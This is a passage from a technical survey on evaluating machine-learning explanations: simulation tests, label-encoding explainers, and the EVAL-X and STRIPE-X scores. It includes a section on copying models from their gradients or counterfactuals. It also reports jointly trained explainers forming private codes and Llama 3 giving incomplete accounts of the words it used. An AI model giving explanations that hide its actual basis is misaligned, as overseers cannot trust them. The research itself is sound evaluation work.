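The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP values depend on the model's behavior far from x₀. But they depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. With continuous data, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each sample point, give each leaf any output, and restore the average by adjusting the tree's output somewhere else, all without changing the SHAP values at x₀.

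A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Some samples use up all of them, leaving none to correct the average, and the SHAP values then exclude combinations of predictions that were possible before.

SHAP is also perfectly consistent, as Dasgupta and colleagues define consistency, because its values add up to the prediction minus a constant. So for deep trees, SHAP explanations are consistent and go beyond the prediction but are still uninformative.

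If an anchor has 95% precision, the student doesn't know which 5% of the cases it covers are exceptions. In a deep tree, the exceptions can be wherever the sample points fall. If the precision is 100%, there are no exceptions, and the student knows the model's decision throughout the region the anchor covers.

People usually get weak counterfactuals, since practical methods search for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $3,000 more. She might reasonably infer that $3,500 more would also be enough, but a deep decision tree could approve her at $3,000 more and reject her at $3,500 more. If the bank adds that her score at $3,000 more would be 0.2 above the cutoff, and that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per $1,000, she can conclude that $3,500 more would also be enough.

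A strong counterfactual is informative without such a limit, but its guarantee may disappoint the applicant. It shows that the bank would have rejected every application closer to hers than the one described, but not how the bank would decide on applications farther away.

### More explanations do not restore certainty

Collecting explanations for many inputs generally doesn't overcome these limits. Günther and colleagues prove that, with one exception, every type of explanation that is fully uninformative alone remains so in any finite collection. A function can ripple around a thousand points as well as around one, and a deep tree can match a thousand sets of SHAP values at once.

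The exception is overlapping anchors, which together can give the student a region where the decision is certain, even when neither anchor is perfect. Suppose that one anchor covers 100 equally likely cases and the model approves 90 of them. A narrower anchor covers 20 of those cases, and the model approves 10. All ten rejections are among those 20 cases, so the model must approve the other 80.

### Guarantees and good guesses

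These theorems concern what the student can conclude with certainty, a demanding standard that ordinary examples also fail. A weak counterfactual is essentially one more input with its decision, and under the theorem it is uninformative for trees of any depth. By the same reasoning, no finite number of examples would let the student rule out any behavior on new inputs. Students still learn from examples because they consider some teachers more plausible than others.

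Explanations can help in the same way. Suppose a student thinks the teacher is equally likely to be the rising line 3x + 1 or the falling line −3x + 13. The student also allows a 10% chance of a tiny ripple around x = 2, which makes the slope there 3 or −3 with equal probability. The explanation is that the slope at x = 2 is 3. A rising teacher would produce this explanation with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and a falling one with probability 0.05. The student should now be 95% confident that the teacher is rising, a gain of about 0.71 bits. If the ripple can be arbitrarily narrow, the explanation is still uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition, because a falling teacher remains possible.

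In the decision tree example, by contrast, ruling out a split at exactly $41,250 teaches nothing to a student whose beliefs are spread smoothly over all possible thresholds, because that student already gave it zero probability. Both explanations are non-trivial and uninformative, but the earlier one still gives a sensible student 0.71 bits.

Günther and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future work the case of students who rule out functions with high probability instead of certainty. They also say that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, and that the larger danger is in medicine, lending and other settings where people expect to rely on them. Their theorems cover tabular data and do not extend to text or language models.

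### Copying a model from its explanations

Research on model extraction shows how much a student can learn in practice. The student is an attacker who sends inputs to a company's model and uses the responses to build a copy. Most of this work treats explanations as a security risk, which assumes that they teach the attacker something.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts with the linear case, in which one gradient reveals every weight of the model. It then gives an algorithm for a neural network with one hidden layer of h units. Each unit switches on or off as the input crosses a boundary, and between boundaries the gradient is constant. The attacker moves along a random line and uses binary search to find where the gradient changes. The size and direction of each change reveal the weights of the unit that switched, up to a plus or minus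 sign. After finding all h units, the attacker solves a set of linear equations for the signs.

With gradients, the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly as h log h and does not depend on the number of input features. Without gradients, it would grow in proportion to h times the number of features. This doesn't contradict the theorems about gradients, because h units allow only a limited number of bends, so the attacker doesn't have to account for a ripple around every point.

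Milli and colleagues also tested networks without such a guarantee. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000. For two larger networks trained on small color photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The advantage was greatest for the simplest models, as the theory suggests. These scores measure accuracy on the true labels, so they don't show whether the copy reproduced the teacher's mistakes.

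Gradients have also helped attackers who start with no real images and generate their own inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists one such attack that reached 81.13% accuracy on the same kind of photographs with 2.5 million queries. A comparable attack without explanations used 20 million queries.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal a model exactly if they are strong enough. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) assume that an attacker can ask for the closest counterfactual within any chosen box. The attacker starts at the center of the input space, say (0.5, 0.5), and receives (0.5, 0.4). The second feature must have a threshold at 0.4, so the attacker splits the space there and repeats the process in each part until no box contains a counterfactual, which means the decision is the same throughout each box. For any finite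 tree, this eventually produces a perfect copy. Few real services would answer such precise requests, but weaker answers can also help. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes an attack that only needs counterfactuals reasonably close to the decision boundary, and gives approximate guarantees for models whose output can't change too quickly as the input changes.

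When an attacker uses explanations to copy a model, a successful attack doesn't prove that the explanations were informative. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an existing attack of this kind on models of tabular data. The attacker ranks features by importance using SHAP or a similar method called LIME, then repeatedly alters the highest-ranked features of known inputs. The attacker asks for the model's decisions on the altered inputs and trains a copy on the results. The attack is scored by the copy's simulation accuracy.

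Across six datasets and five types of model, choosing features by their SHAP ranking changed the score by −0.16 percentage points compared with choosing them at random (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35). For LIME the difference was −0.64 points (−2.53 to 1.18). The rankings helped with some models and hurt with others. The copy never trained on the importance scores themselves, so the experiment doesn't rule out other ways of learning from them.

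LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges and reports the edges of the range that contains the input's value. Using these edges to choose new feature values raised the score by 6.66 points on average and by 40.9 points in the best case. But by default the edges are the quartiles of a background dataset, so they would be the same for any model. This makes them trivial in the sense of Günther and colleagues.

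The edges helped because they led the attacker to ask about better inputs. The proof that restatements are worthless applies to students who have the same examples, but these attackers ended up with different ones. They still learned about the model only from its decisions. In the 12 cases where the edges clearly helped, Magara and colleagues replaced them with edges that the attacker calculated from its own data, and the gains were just as large. The service's edges had a consistent advantage only when the attacker's data lacked most of the classes that the model could predict. In those cases, the service's edges gave the attacker information about the missing data but none about the model.

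## A test with deliberately empty explanations in film reviews

The proof that restatements are worthless applies to a student that uses its data perfectly, which no neural network does. To see how real students respond, Pruthi and colleagues trained some on highlighting that contained only the teacher's decision and compared them with students given genuine highlighting, random highlighting or no highlighting.

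The teacher was BERT, a language model from Google, trained for this test to sort film reviews from the website IMDb into positive and negative. The students were two sizes of BERT and two versions of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. All four students learned from reviews that the teacher had not trained on.

Every explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review, about as many as people had marked in an earlier dataset, so no method could score higher just by highlighting more words. The students saw the highlighting only during training.

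### Two ways to learn from highlighting

The first training method, attention regularization, works on students with an attention mechanism. Such a network gives each word a weight that affects how much the word contributes to the result, and the weights add up to 1. Training then goes as follows:

1. The student reads a review and predicts the teacher's decision.
2. The program turns the highlighting into target weights, which are equal for all highlighted words and almost zero for the rest.
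3. It compares the target with the student's own attention weights.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce both the error in the prediction and the gap between the weights.

In symbols, the student minimizes

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ KL(α_exp ‖ α_S)

Here y is the teacher's decision on the review x, α_exp is the target, α_S is the student's attention, and λ determines how much the highlighting counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another. In a 20-word review with two highlighted words, each highlighted word has a target weight of about 0.5. A student that spreads its attention evenly gives every word 0.05, and the divergence is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If the student raises its attention on each highlighted word to 0.25, the divergence falls to about 0.7.

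Multitask learning doesn't require an attention mechanism. The student has to predict the decision and also mark the words that the explanation would highlight:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x)

where e is the highlighting. The two tasks have separate output layers but share the network underneath, so practice at marking words changes how the student represents a review when it classifies one. The student never reads the highlighting as an input, which is why it can manage without it at test time.

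### Highlighting that encodes the verdict

Pruthi and colleagues call their empty explanation "trivial". It highlights the first 10% of a review's words if the teacher's decision is positive and the next 10% if the decision is negative. In a 200-word review, that means words 1 to 20 or words 21 to 40.

This highlighting depends only on the length of the review and the teacher's decision, so two teachers that agree on a review would get identical highlighting. The students already had the decision, because it was the label they were learning to predict. Two of the proof's three premises therefore hold exactly, and the only one that fails is the premise that the student is perfect.

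Random highlighting also meets those two premises, and it doesn't even contain the decision. An ideal student would score the same with trivial highlighting, random highlighting and none. The real students did not. The table gives their simulation accuracy in percent, along with the results for two genuine methods:

| Student | Training method | Reviews | None | Random | Trivial | Integrated gradients | Attention |
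|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Attention regularization | 1,000 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| BERT-base | Attention regularization | 2,000 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| BERT-base | Multitask | 4,000 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| BERT-large | Attention regularization | 1,000 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| BiLSTM with attention | Attention regularization | 1,000 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
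| BiLSTM with attention | Attention regularization | 2,000 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| BiLSTM | Multitask | 4,000 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| BiLSTM | Multitask | 8,000 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 88.3 |

Trivial highlighting did worse than no highlighting in 11 of the 14 combinations of student, method and number of reviews, and better in the other three. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that it does not outperform the control, so nobody can cheat their test this way. They point out that the same highlighting would get a perfect score in an earlier test by Treviso and Martins, in which the student sees the explanation of the item it has to predict.

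The drop for BERT-base with 2,000 reviews and both drops for the BiLSTM with attention are statistically significant (p < 0.05). BERT-base's drop from 91.5% to 82.8% with 1,000 reviews is twice as large as its drop with 2,000 but is not significant, probably because repeated training runs varied more with fewer reviews. The BiLSTM's rise from 71.1% to 77.4% isn't significant either. So there is good evidence that trivial highlighting sometimes hurts a student, but no good evidence that it ever helped one.

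### Zero information, but not zero effect

An ideal student would work out that the highlighting is a code for the decision and ignore it. A network trained with attention regularization can't ignore it, because its training loss rises whenever its attention departs from the highlighting. The trivial code pulls its attention toward the first fifth of every review, wherever the critic's opinion is. The student also can't follow the code on a new review without knowing the decision, since the decision determines which tenth to look at. Pruthi and colleagues did not test this account of the damage, but the damage shrinks with more data, as one would expect if the student can partly learn to compensate for it. In the 2020 version of their paper, BERT-base lost 11.5 points with 500 reviews and 1.4 points with 8,000.

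Over many reviews, random highlighting favors no particular part of the text, so a student can do no better than spread its attention evenly. With attention regularization, random highlighting always left the student's accuracy within a point of its accuracy without highlighting.

Multitask learning has a different effect. The trivial code makes the second task nearly a copy of the first, because choosing which tenth of a review to mark amounts to choosing the class. This made little difference for BERT, but the BiLSTM gained 6.3 points at 4,000 reviews. Someone might take that gain as proof that a restatement had taught the student something about the teacher.

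The random control makes that reading hard to defend. Random highlighting raised the same student's accuracy by 4.7 points, about three-quarters as much. Most of the gain therefore required no information, not even about the decision. A pointless extra task might still help a network, for example by making the training examples harder to memorize. The remaining 1.6 points could easily be chance.

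The control also matters for judging real explanation methods. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a blank one, raised the BiLSTM's score from 71.1% with no highlighting to 74.8%, but random highlighting scored 1.0 point higher. Three other methods, including LIME, scored between 77.0% and 77.3%. In this one setting, a code for the decision scored higher than four of the seven real methods, but with 8,000 reviews it scored lower than all seven.

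A fair measure of what an explanation's content contributes is therefore how much more it helps the student than random highlighting of the same size. Its advantage over no explanation also includes any gain or loss from giving the student an extra task.

### Highlighting that did help

The most effective explanations highlighted the words to which the teacher gave the most attention. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient as the input changes gradually from a blank reference to the real review, usually ranked second. With attention-based highlighting on 2,000 reviews, BERT-base reached 95.2%, slightly more than the 94.9% it reached with 8,000 reviews and no explanations. The trivial highlighting marked the same number of words in the same format, so the gap between 93.9% and 82.8% in the first row of the table is due to which words were highlighted.

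Attention-based explanations may have done best because the training method adjusts attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that these explanations also helped the BiLSTM without an attention mechanism, which could learn from them only through multitask training. This is a fair answer, though the advantage over random highlighting was only 2.3 points with 4,000 reviews and 1.9 with 8,000.

The order of the other methods depended more on the student. DeepLIFT beat LIME by 0.7 points when BERT-base learned from 1,000 reviews, but lost to it by 2.3 points when the plain BiLSTM learned from 4,000. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.52 across pairs of settings that differed in the student, the training method or both, and 0.95 when they changed only technical details of one kind of student,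 such as its size and learning rate. Agreement with two common faithfulness scores, which measure how the teacher's output changes when only the highlighted words are kept or when they are removed, ranged from −0.06 to 0.76.

The experiment with human explanations shows how much the training method matters. With 600 reviews, the human highlighting that had raised accuracy by six points under attention regularization brought the same student no gain under multitask learning. With 1,200 reviews, multitask learning did bring a gain, from 81.1% to 82.5%. A low score can therefore mean that the student had no good way to use an informative explanation.

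Pruthi and colleagues then damaged the human highlighting to check that the score would fall. They erased each mark with a set probability, raising it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and found a correlation of −0.72 between the amount of erasure and the student's accuracy. At a probability of 1, no marks are left. The test therefore shows that the score reflects how much of a good explanation remains, which is easier to measure than whether an explanation is good or misleading.

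They also tried the design on question answering. The teacher finds an answer in a passage and links phrases in the question to phrases in the passage, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". One training method rewarded the student for linking the same phrases. With 250 examples, this method raised the student's score for overlap with the teacher's answers from 25.0 to 32.9 out of 100. With 16,000 examples, the gain was 0.6 points. These experiments had no random or trivial control, so some of the gain might have come from the extra task.

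### The same test with people

People did not show the benefit that the networks did. Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, each of which learned from a different kind of highlighting. Average simulation accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlighting. None of the differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.14, for random highlighting against attention. With groups this small, the study can't show that random highlighting was better, or that real explanations were useless. It also had no group without highlighting, so it doesn't measure how highlighting of any kind affected people's predictions.

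Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people need more than a few fixed examples, and suggested letting them query the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a study in which participants could do this during training by changing the examples and watching the model's predictions and explanations change. Their accuracy was only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve it. This was true even for a simple linear model that gives every word a fixed weight.

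Machine students may still help researchers decide what to test on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on the same information that participants in a planned study would see. Where the networks showed a significant gap between two explanation methods, people showed a similar gap. Chen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from small differences, and they don't treat a network's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

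In one of their tests, the network receives a case with its explanation and predicts the model's decision, so an explanation that encoded the decision would let it score 100%. In another, the network also receives the decision and has to say whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased, so restating the decision would add no information.

### The teacher's weights as a perfect explanation

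An explanation that consists of all the teacher's weights is the opposite extreme from a restatement. It would earn a perfect score even for a large network, whose weights no person could make sense of. Pruthi and colleagues call this an apparent "bug" in their framework.

A complete description of a simple model can also be a good explanation of it. For a linear model with only a few weights, the 2020 version of the paper accepts the full set as a reasonable explanation. In the eight-digit example, the position of the copied digit fully describes the teacher and is also an excellent explanation.

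For larger models, they suggest restricting explanations to forms that people can understand. They also suggest averaging over students with different structures, because a BiLSTM can't use a direct copy of BERT's weights. Averaging seems the weaker remedy, since a student of any structure that was given the teacher's weights could run the teacher on new reviews and learn from its decisions. In practice, the two training methods prevent this by accepting only highlighting. The restriction on form is therefore the main safeguard, and simulation accuracy alone doesn't show that an explanation is suitable for people.

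The restriction limits the experiments to comparing explanations in a single format. A sentence and a set of highlighted words may hold different amounts of information, and a student has to learn from each in a different way. Pruthi and colleagues leave comparisons between formats to later work. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* has since applied the design to written explanations from language models.

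### Training the explainer through the student

If a student's success measures the quality of an explanation, one can also train an explainer to make students succeed. Fernandes and colleagues do this by repeating a short cycle:

1. The explainer highlights words in some training reviews.
2. The student takes one training step toward matching the teacher's decisions and the highlighting.
3. The program measures how well the updated student predicts the teacher on other reviews, where it has no highlighting.
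4. It adjusts the explainer in the direction that would have made those predictions better.

The teacher stays fixed. The explainer combines the teacher's attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights inside the network, and learns how much each head should count. The film-review experiment used 48 heads.

Students trained on 1,000 reviews matched the teacher on 83.4% of new reviews without explanations, 85.7% with a plain average of all heads, and 92.6% with the learned explanations. On a task using 4,500 photographs of 100 kinds of object, the learned explanations raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

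Such an explainer probably wouldn't drift into restating the decision. The student has no explanation in step 3, so a code for the decision wouldn't help it with a new review. The explainer would also have difficulty writing such a code, since it can only set one weight per head and must use the same weights for every review.

The explainer might still produce highlighting that makes the student easier to train without conveying much about the teacher. A comparison with random highlighting would test this, but the main comparisons are with no explanation and five existing methods. The nine-point gain is about twice the largest gain Pruthi and colleagues got from random highlighting, so the content of the highlighting probably accounts for a good part of it, although the students were different.

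Some genuine explanations lowered students' accuracy. With 1,000 reviews, students scored 83.4% without explanations, 81.8% with integrated gradients, and 81.2% with the gradient multiplied by the input. Both methods use the teacher's internals, so neither just restates its decision. Students had to imitate these explanations with their attention, which may have been a poor fit. A score below the baseline therefore doesn't show that an explanation is empty.

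### Random errors and consistent errors

Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the design to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. They trained pairs of students from identical starting points, one with explanations and one without, and took the median difference over 25 repetitions. Their students predicted the correct labels in a dataset, so the experiments measure how much explanations help with that task rather than with simulating a model.

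In one artificial dataset, a red and yellow star marked one class of graph and a red and green ring marked the other. Each graph also contained a blue shape unrelated to its class. With 100 training graphs, highlighting the red shapes improved students' accuracy by 12 percentage points, while random highlighting did not change it. But when highlights on blue shapes replaced at least 80% of the correct ones, students did significantly worse than students without explanations.

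A program could find the blue shapes without knowing how the classes work, so highlighting them gives an ideal student no more information than random marks do. Teufel and colleagues suggest that random marks are harmless because students can't learn to reproduce them. The blue highlighting is consistent, so students learn to rely on the wrong part of the graph. This explanation also fits the film reviews, where the trivial code had a partly learnable pattern and generally did more damage than random highlighting.

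They did not test an explanation that only encodes the label. Their experiment on how well molecules dissolve in water includes an explanation they call trivial, which uses chemical intuition to highlight carbon atoms as lowering solubility and oxygen and nitrogen atoms as raising it. One can apply this rule without knowing a molecule's solubility, but it is not quite empty. Somebody chose those atoms because the rule is roughly true, and a student who knows no chemistry could learn from that choice.

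The chemical rule reduced the students' mean squared error by 0.03, which was not significant. Explanations from a trained network reduced it by 0.23. But the students had the same architecture as that network, which may have made its explanations easier for them to use.

### Scoring explanations without a student

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object to using trained students at all. They argue that a capable student can find patterns in its data that the explanation never supplied, and that the ranking of two explanations can reverse when the student changes. Including a control student that gets no explanation addresses much of the first problem. The results for DeepLIFT and LIME show that the second problem does occur.

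Their alternative is to turn the explanation itself into a predictor. Suppose a model estimates house prices. A partial dependence plot gives one curve for each feature, showing the model's average prediction at each value of, say, floor area. To predict the model's output for a new house, one reads the value off each curve, measured from the curve's average, and adds these values to the model's average prediction:

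g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + ... + c_p(x_p)

Only the constant a needs training. SHAP gives scores for individual cases rather than curves, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases by each feature's value, divide them into 20 groups and average the scores within each group.

R² measures success as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictor reproduces. Always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictors score below 0. Over 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values along each curve brought all three scores below 0, so the score depends on the content of the explanation. The fixed formula can't represent combinations of features, such as a garden that adds value only outside the city.

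Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged explanations to test other measures, checking how often each ranked the intact explanation above a damaged version. Guessing would be right half the time. Their own measure was right in 96.7% of comparisons, and an established measure called faithfulness correlation was right in 98.0%. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on few features were right only about a third of the time. Another measure, infidelity, worked when the damage was added noise but ranked shuffled curves above intact ones in about two-thirds of cases.

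A restatement would do well under the new score, as one of their controls shows. They replaced every feature's SHAP score with the model's entire prediction, then built curves in the usual way. Adding these curves up would count the prediction once for every feature, so they fitted a coefficient to each curve, and did the same for the genuine methods. The control scored 0.781, higher than LIME at 0.762 but lower than partial dependence at 0.805 and SHAP at 0.823.

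The control depends on the model only through its predictions, so it is a restatement. It scores well because the first premise of the proof does not hold. The predictor can get the model's outputs only from the explanation, and a restatement supplies them. The informative figure for SHAP is therefore its margin of 0.042 over the control, which is small but statistically significant. Selbæk and Hammer included the control to show that their averaging step was not responsible for the results. They write that the control lost to every explanation method, which is true of the methods in that comparison, but LIME was not among them.

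They also warn against a construction that turns SHAP into a restatement by accident. Since the SHAP scores for a case add up to the model's output minus its average output, it might seem natural to predict a new case by averaging those sums over nearby cases and adding the average output back. But the individual scores then cancel out:

average output + Σ wᵢ × (f(xᵢ) − average output) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)

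where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Say the average output is 0.5 and two equally close cases have outputs of 0.9 and 0.3. Their SHAP scores must add up to 0.4 and −0.2, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is just the average of the two outputs. If the scores for the first case were 0.3 and 0.1, someone could replace them with −5 and 5.4 and get the same prediction.

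## Highlighted words that spell out the decision

The trivial highlighting usually lowered students' accuracy when they saw it only during training. A student who sees it while predicting can read the decision directly from the highlighted words.

### The explanation game

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as communication. A teacher makes a decision about a text. An explainer sees both the text and the decision, and sends a student a few words from the text. The student guesses the decision from those words. The score is simulation accuracy, which is how often the guess matches the teacher's decision, but when the texts are film reviews, the student sees only those words and not the rest of the review.

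If half of the decisions are positive, each one carries only 1 bit of information, which a single word can convey. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an explainer that sends a full stop for a positive decision and a comma for a negative one. The student would then predict every decision correctly without learning anything about which features of a review the teacher's decisions depend on.

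This is a particular danger when the explainer and the student train together, because training can lead them to agree on a code. Treviso and Martins tried joint training with four constraints:

- The student is a linear model that adds up one weight per word. A more powerful student might do well even with bad explanations.
- The explainer can't send stopwords, which are very common words such as "the".
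- By the end of training, the explainer sees the teacher's decision only 20% of the time.
- The explainer also has to predict the teacher's internal state, which gives it a reason to follow how the teacher reached its decision.

Pruthi and colleagues think that such constraints probably solve only part of the problem. A code could still work under all four, because the explainer reads the whole text and can work out the likely decision. A linear student can give "film" a positive weight and "movie" a negative one, and neither is a stopword. The game does block codes based on position, because the message is an unordered collection of words, so the trivial highlighting would need a student who can see where the words were in the review.

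Treviso and Martins tested the jointly trained explainer on 200 film reviews. Its messages averaged 2.7 words. Given these messages, the machine student matched the teacher's decision 98.5% of the time, and people matched it 96.75% of the time.

They also tested it on a task where the teacher decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The student saw one sentence in full and a few words from the other. With joint training, the machine student matched the teacher on 93.5% of pairs and people matched it on 58.0%. When the explainer just sent the words with the most attention, the machine matched the teacher on 76.5% and people on 72.0%. Joint training raised the machine's agreement with the teacher but lowered people's, which is what we would expect if the explainer and the machine had developed a private code. Treviso and Martins conclude only that the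 task needs more sophisticated explainers.

The high human score on film reviews makes a private code unlikely there, but the explainer could still be merely restating the decision in a code anyone can understand. For example, it could send "wonderful" with positive decisions and "awful" with negative ones whenever the review contains those words.

### How explainers learn a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that explainers can learn codes without anyone intending it. The paper studies methods that train two networks together. A selector picks parts of the input, and a predictor predicts the label from those parts. Training rewards accurate predictions and small selections.

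If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution provably picks at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and then picks, say, feature 3 for class 3. The predictor can infer the class from which feature was picked and ignore the feature's value.

A method called L2X did this with handwritten digits. It showed its predictor only one of the 784 pixels in each image, yet the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, which is more than the roughly 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

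To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate model, EVAL-X, on inputs in which a coin toss determines whether to hide each feature. The coin tosses have nothing to do with the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to read a label from the choice of visible features. It has to use their values. The researchers then give it the explainer's selections:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
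|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy with EVAL-X is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers' own method, REAL-X, avoids the problem by training its predictor on random selections too. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last with 3.57.

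An earlier test called ROAR trains a new model on inputs altered according to the explanations. Jethani and colleagues point out that this model can learn the code the explainer uses to signal the decision, which makes the code look like evidence for that decision.

Some networks that classify graphs select part of the input and classify from it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls the resulting explanations "Trivial Explanations" because they only have to let the model reproduce its prediction. Suppose one classifier accepts any molecule that contains a bond, and another accepts only molecules in which every atom has a bond. If every atom in a molecule has a bond, two bonded atoms are enough to reproduce either classifier's decision, so a student can't tell from them which classifier made the decision. The selections may also be unstable. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises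 in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes networks that score a graph's links differently when rerun on their own explanations.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise account of what these codes have in common. Suppose an explanation selects a set of inputs v, which have the values a. Let E_v be 1 when the explanation selects v and 0 when it selects something else. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

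y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a

where y is the label. In other words, the choice of words helps predict the label beyond what the chosen words reveal. The label can be the true answer or, if the aim is to explain a model, the model's decision.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. If c is 0, the label depends on b in the same way. The explanation highlights whichever of a and b the label depends on, but never c.

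Suppose that a is 1. Someone who knows only this should reason as follows:

- Half the time c is 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9.
- Half the time c is 0, and the label depends on b, so it is 1 with probability 0.5.
- The overall probability is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7.

If the explanation highlights a, however, c must be 1, so the probability rises to 0.9. The coin's value accounts for 0.7, and the choice to highlight it adds the other 0.2. The reader's uncertainty about the label is 0.88 bits given the value of a. Also knowing whether the explanation highlighted a lowers this to 0.73 bits on average, so the choice gives about 0.15 bits of information about the label.

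Highlighting c as well would remove the encoding. The value of c already shows which other coin matters, so the choice adds nothing.

A similar effect may explain why, in the explanation game, students who received the ten words with the most attention labeled 89.5% of film reviews correctly, while a model of the same kind that read the entire reviews scored 89.0%. The full reviews also contained those ten words, so the higher score may come from which words were chosen. A short message may also be easier for a linear model to use.

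Encoding differs from restating. In the coin example, the highlighting depends on which coin the label copied, and two teachers could reach the same decision by copying different coins. A student who sees all three coins and the highlighting could use it to work out the teacher's rule, but Puli and colleagues' definition concerns what a reader can learn from the highlighted part alone. Conversely, an explanation that always highlights the first word of a review is not encoding, but it contains no information about the teacher.

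### Which scores a code can fool

Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

They prove that ROAR and a test called FRESH are not even weak detectors. In their formalization, both tests remove the highlighted inputs and check how well a model can predict the label from the rest. The worse the prediction, the better the score. In the coin example, removing the coin that matters leaves two that give no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score.

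EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. In this analysis, its score is the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator gives to the correct label. The best score in the coin example is −0.33, and someone with no information gets −0.69. To fix the ranking, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information in the choice)

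They set α to 20 in their experiments. The information in this formula uses natural logarithms, so the 0.15 bits in the example become 0.10 and the penalty is about 2.0. The scores are then:

| Highlighted coins | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| a or b, whichever matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| c, and a or b, whichever matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

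EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, but it ranks the encoding explanation above the one that always highlights c. STRIPE-X reverses those two. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. A student trying to learn the teacher's rule would learn nothing from a highlight that is always on c, but could learn a lot from seeing which of the other coins mattered.

The proof for STRIPE-X shows only that for any pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, some large enough α ranks them correctly. A weaker encoding may require a larger α, so no fixed value is guaranteed to rank every such pair correctly.

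Puli and colleagues tested EVAL-X and STRIPE-X on images containing two animal pictures, with a patch of color that determined which picture the label described. Highlighting only the relevant animal is encoding, because it hides the color. EVAL-X gave this method −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave to always highlighting the same picture. STRIPE-X ranked the encoding lower, at −0.87 against −0.61. A code based only on position scored −0.69 on EVAL-X and −5.95 on STRIPE-X, the lowest of the three on both.

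REAL-X, the method designed to avoid codes, also encoded in this test. Since it could select only one of the four patches, it selected the relevant animal and left out the color on every image. In the 2021 experiments on artificial data, where it could select more features, it always included the feature that played the color's role.

Language models can leave out the same kind of information. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to Llama 3 that described a day with one adjective and a movie with another. Some reviews ended with "that is it" and others with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to judge the sentiment about the movie and select every word it had used to make that judgment. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below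 −0.69, the lowest possible score without encoding.

### Passing EVAL-X with only the label

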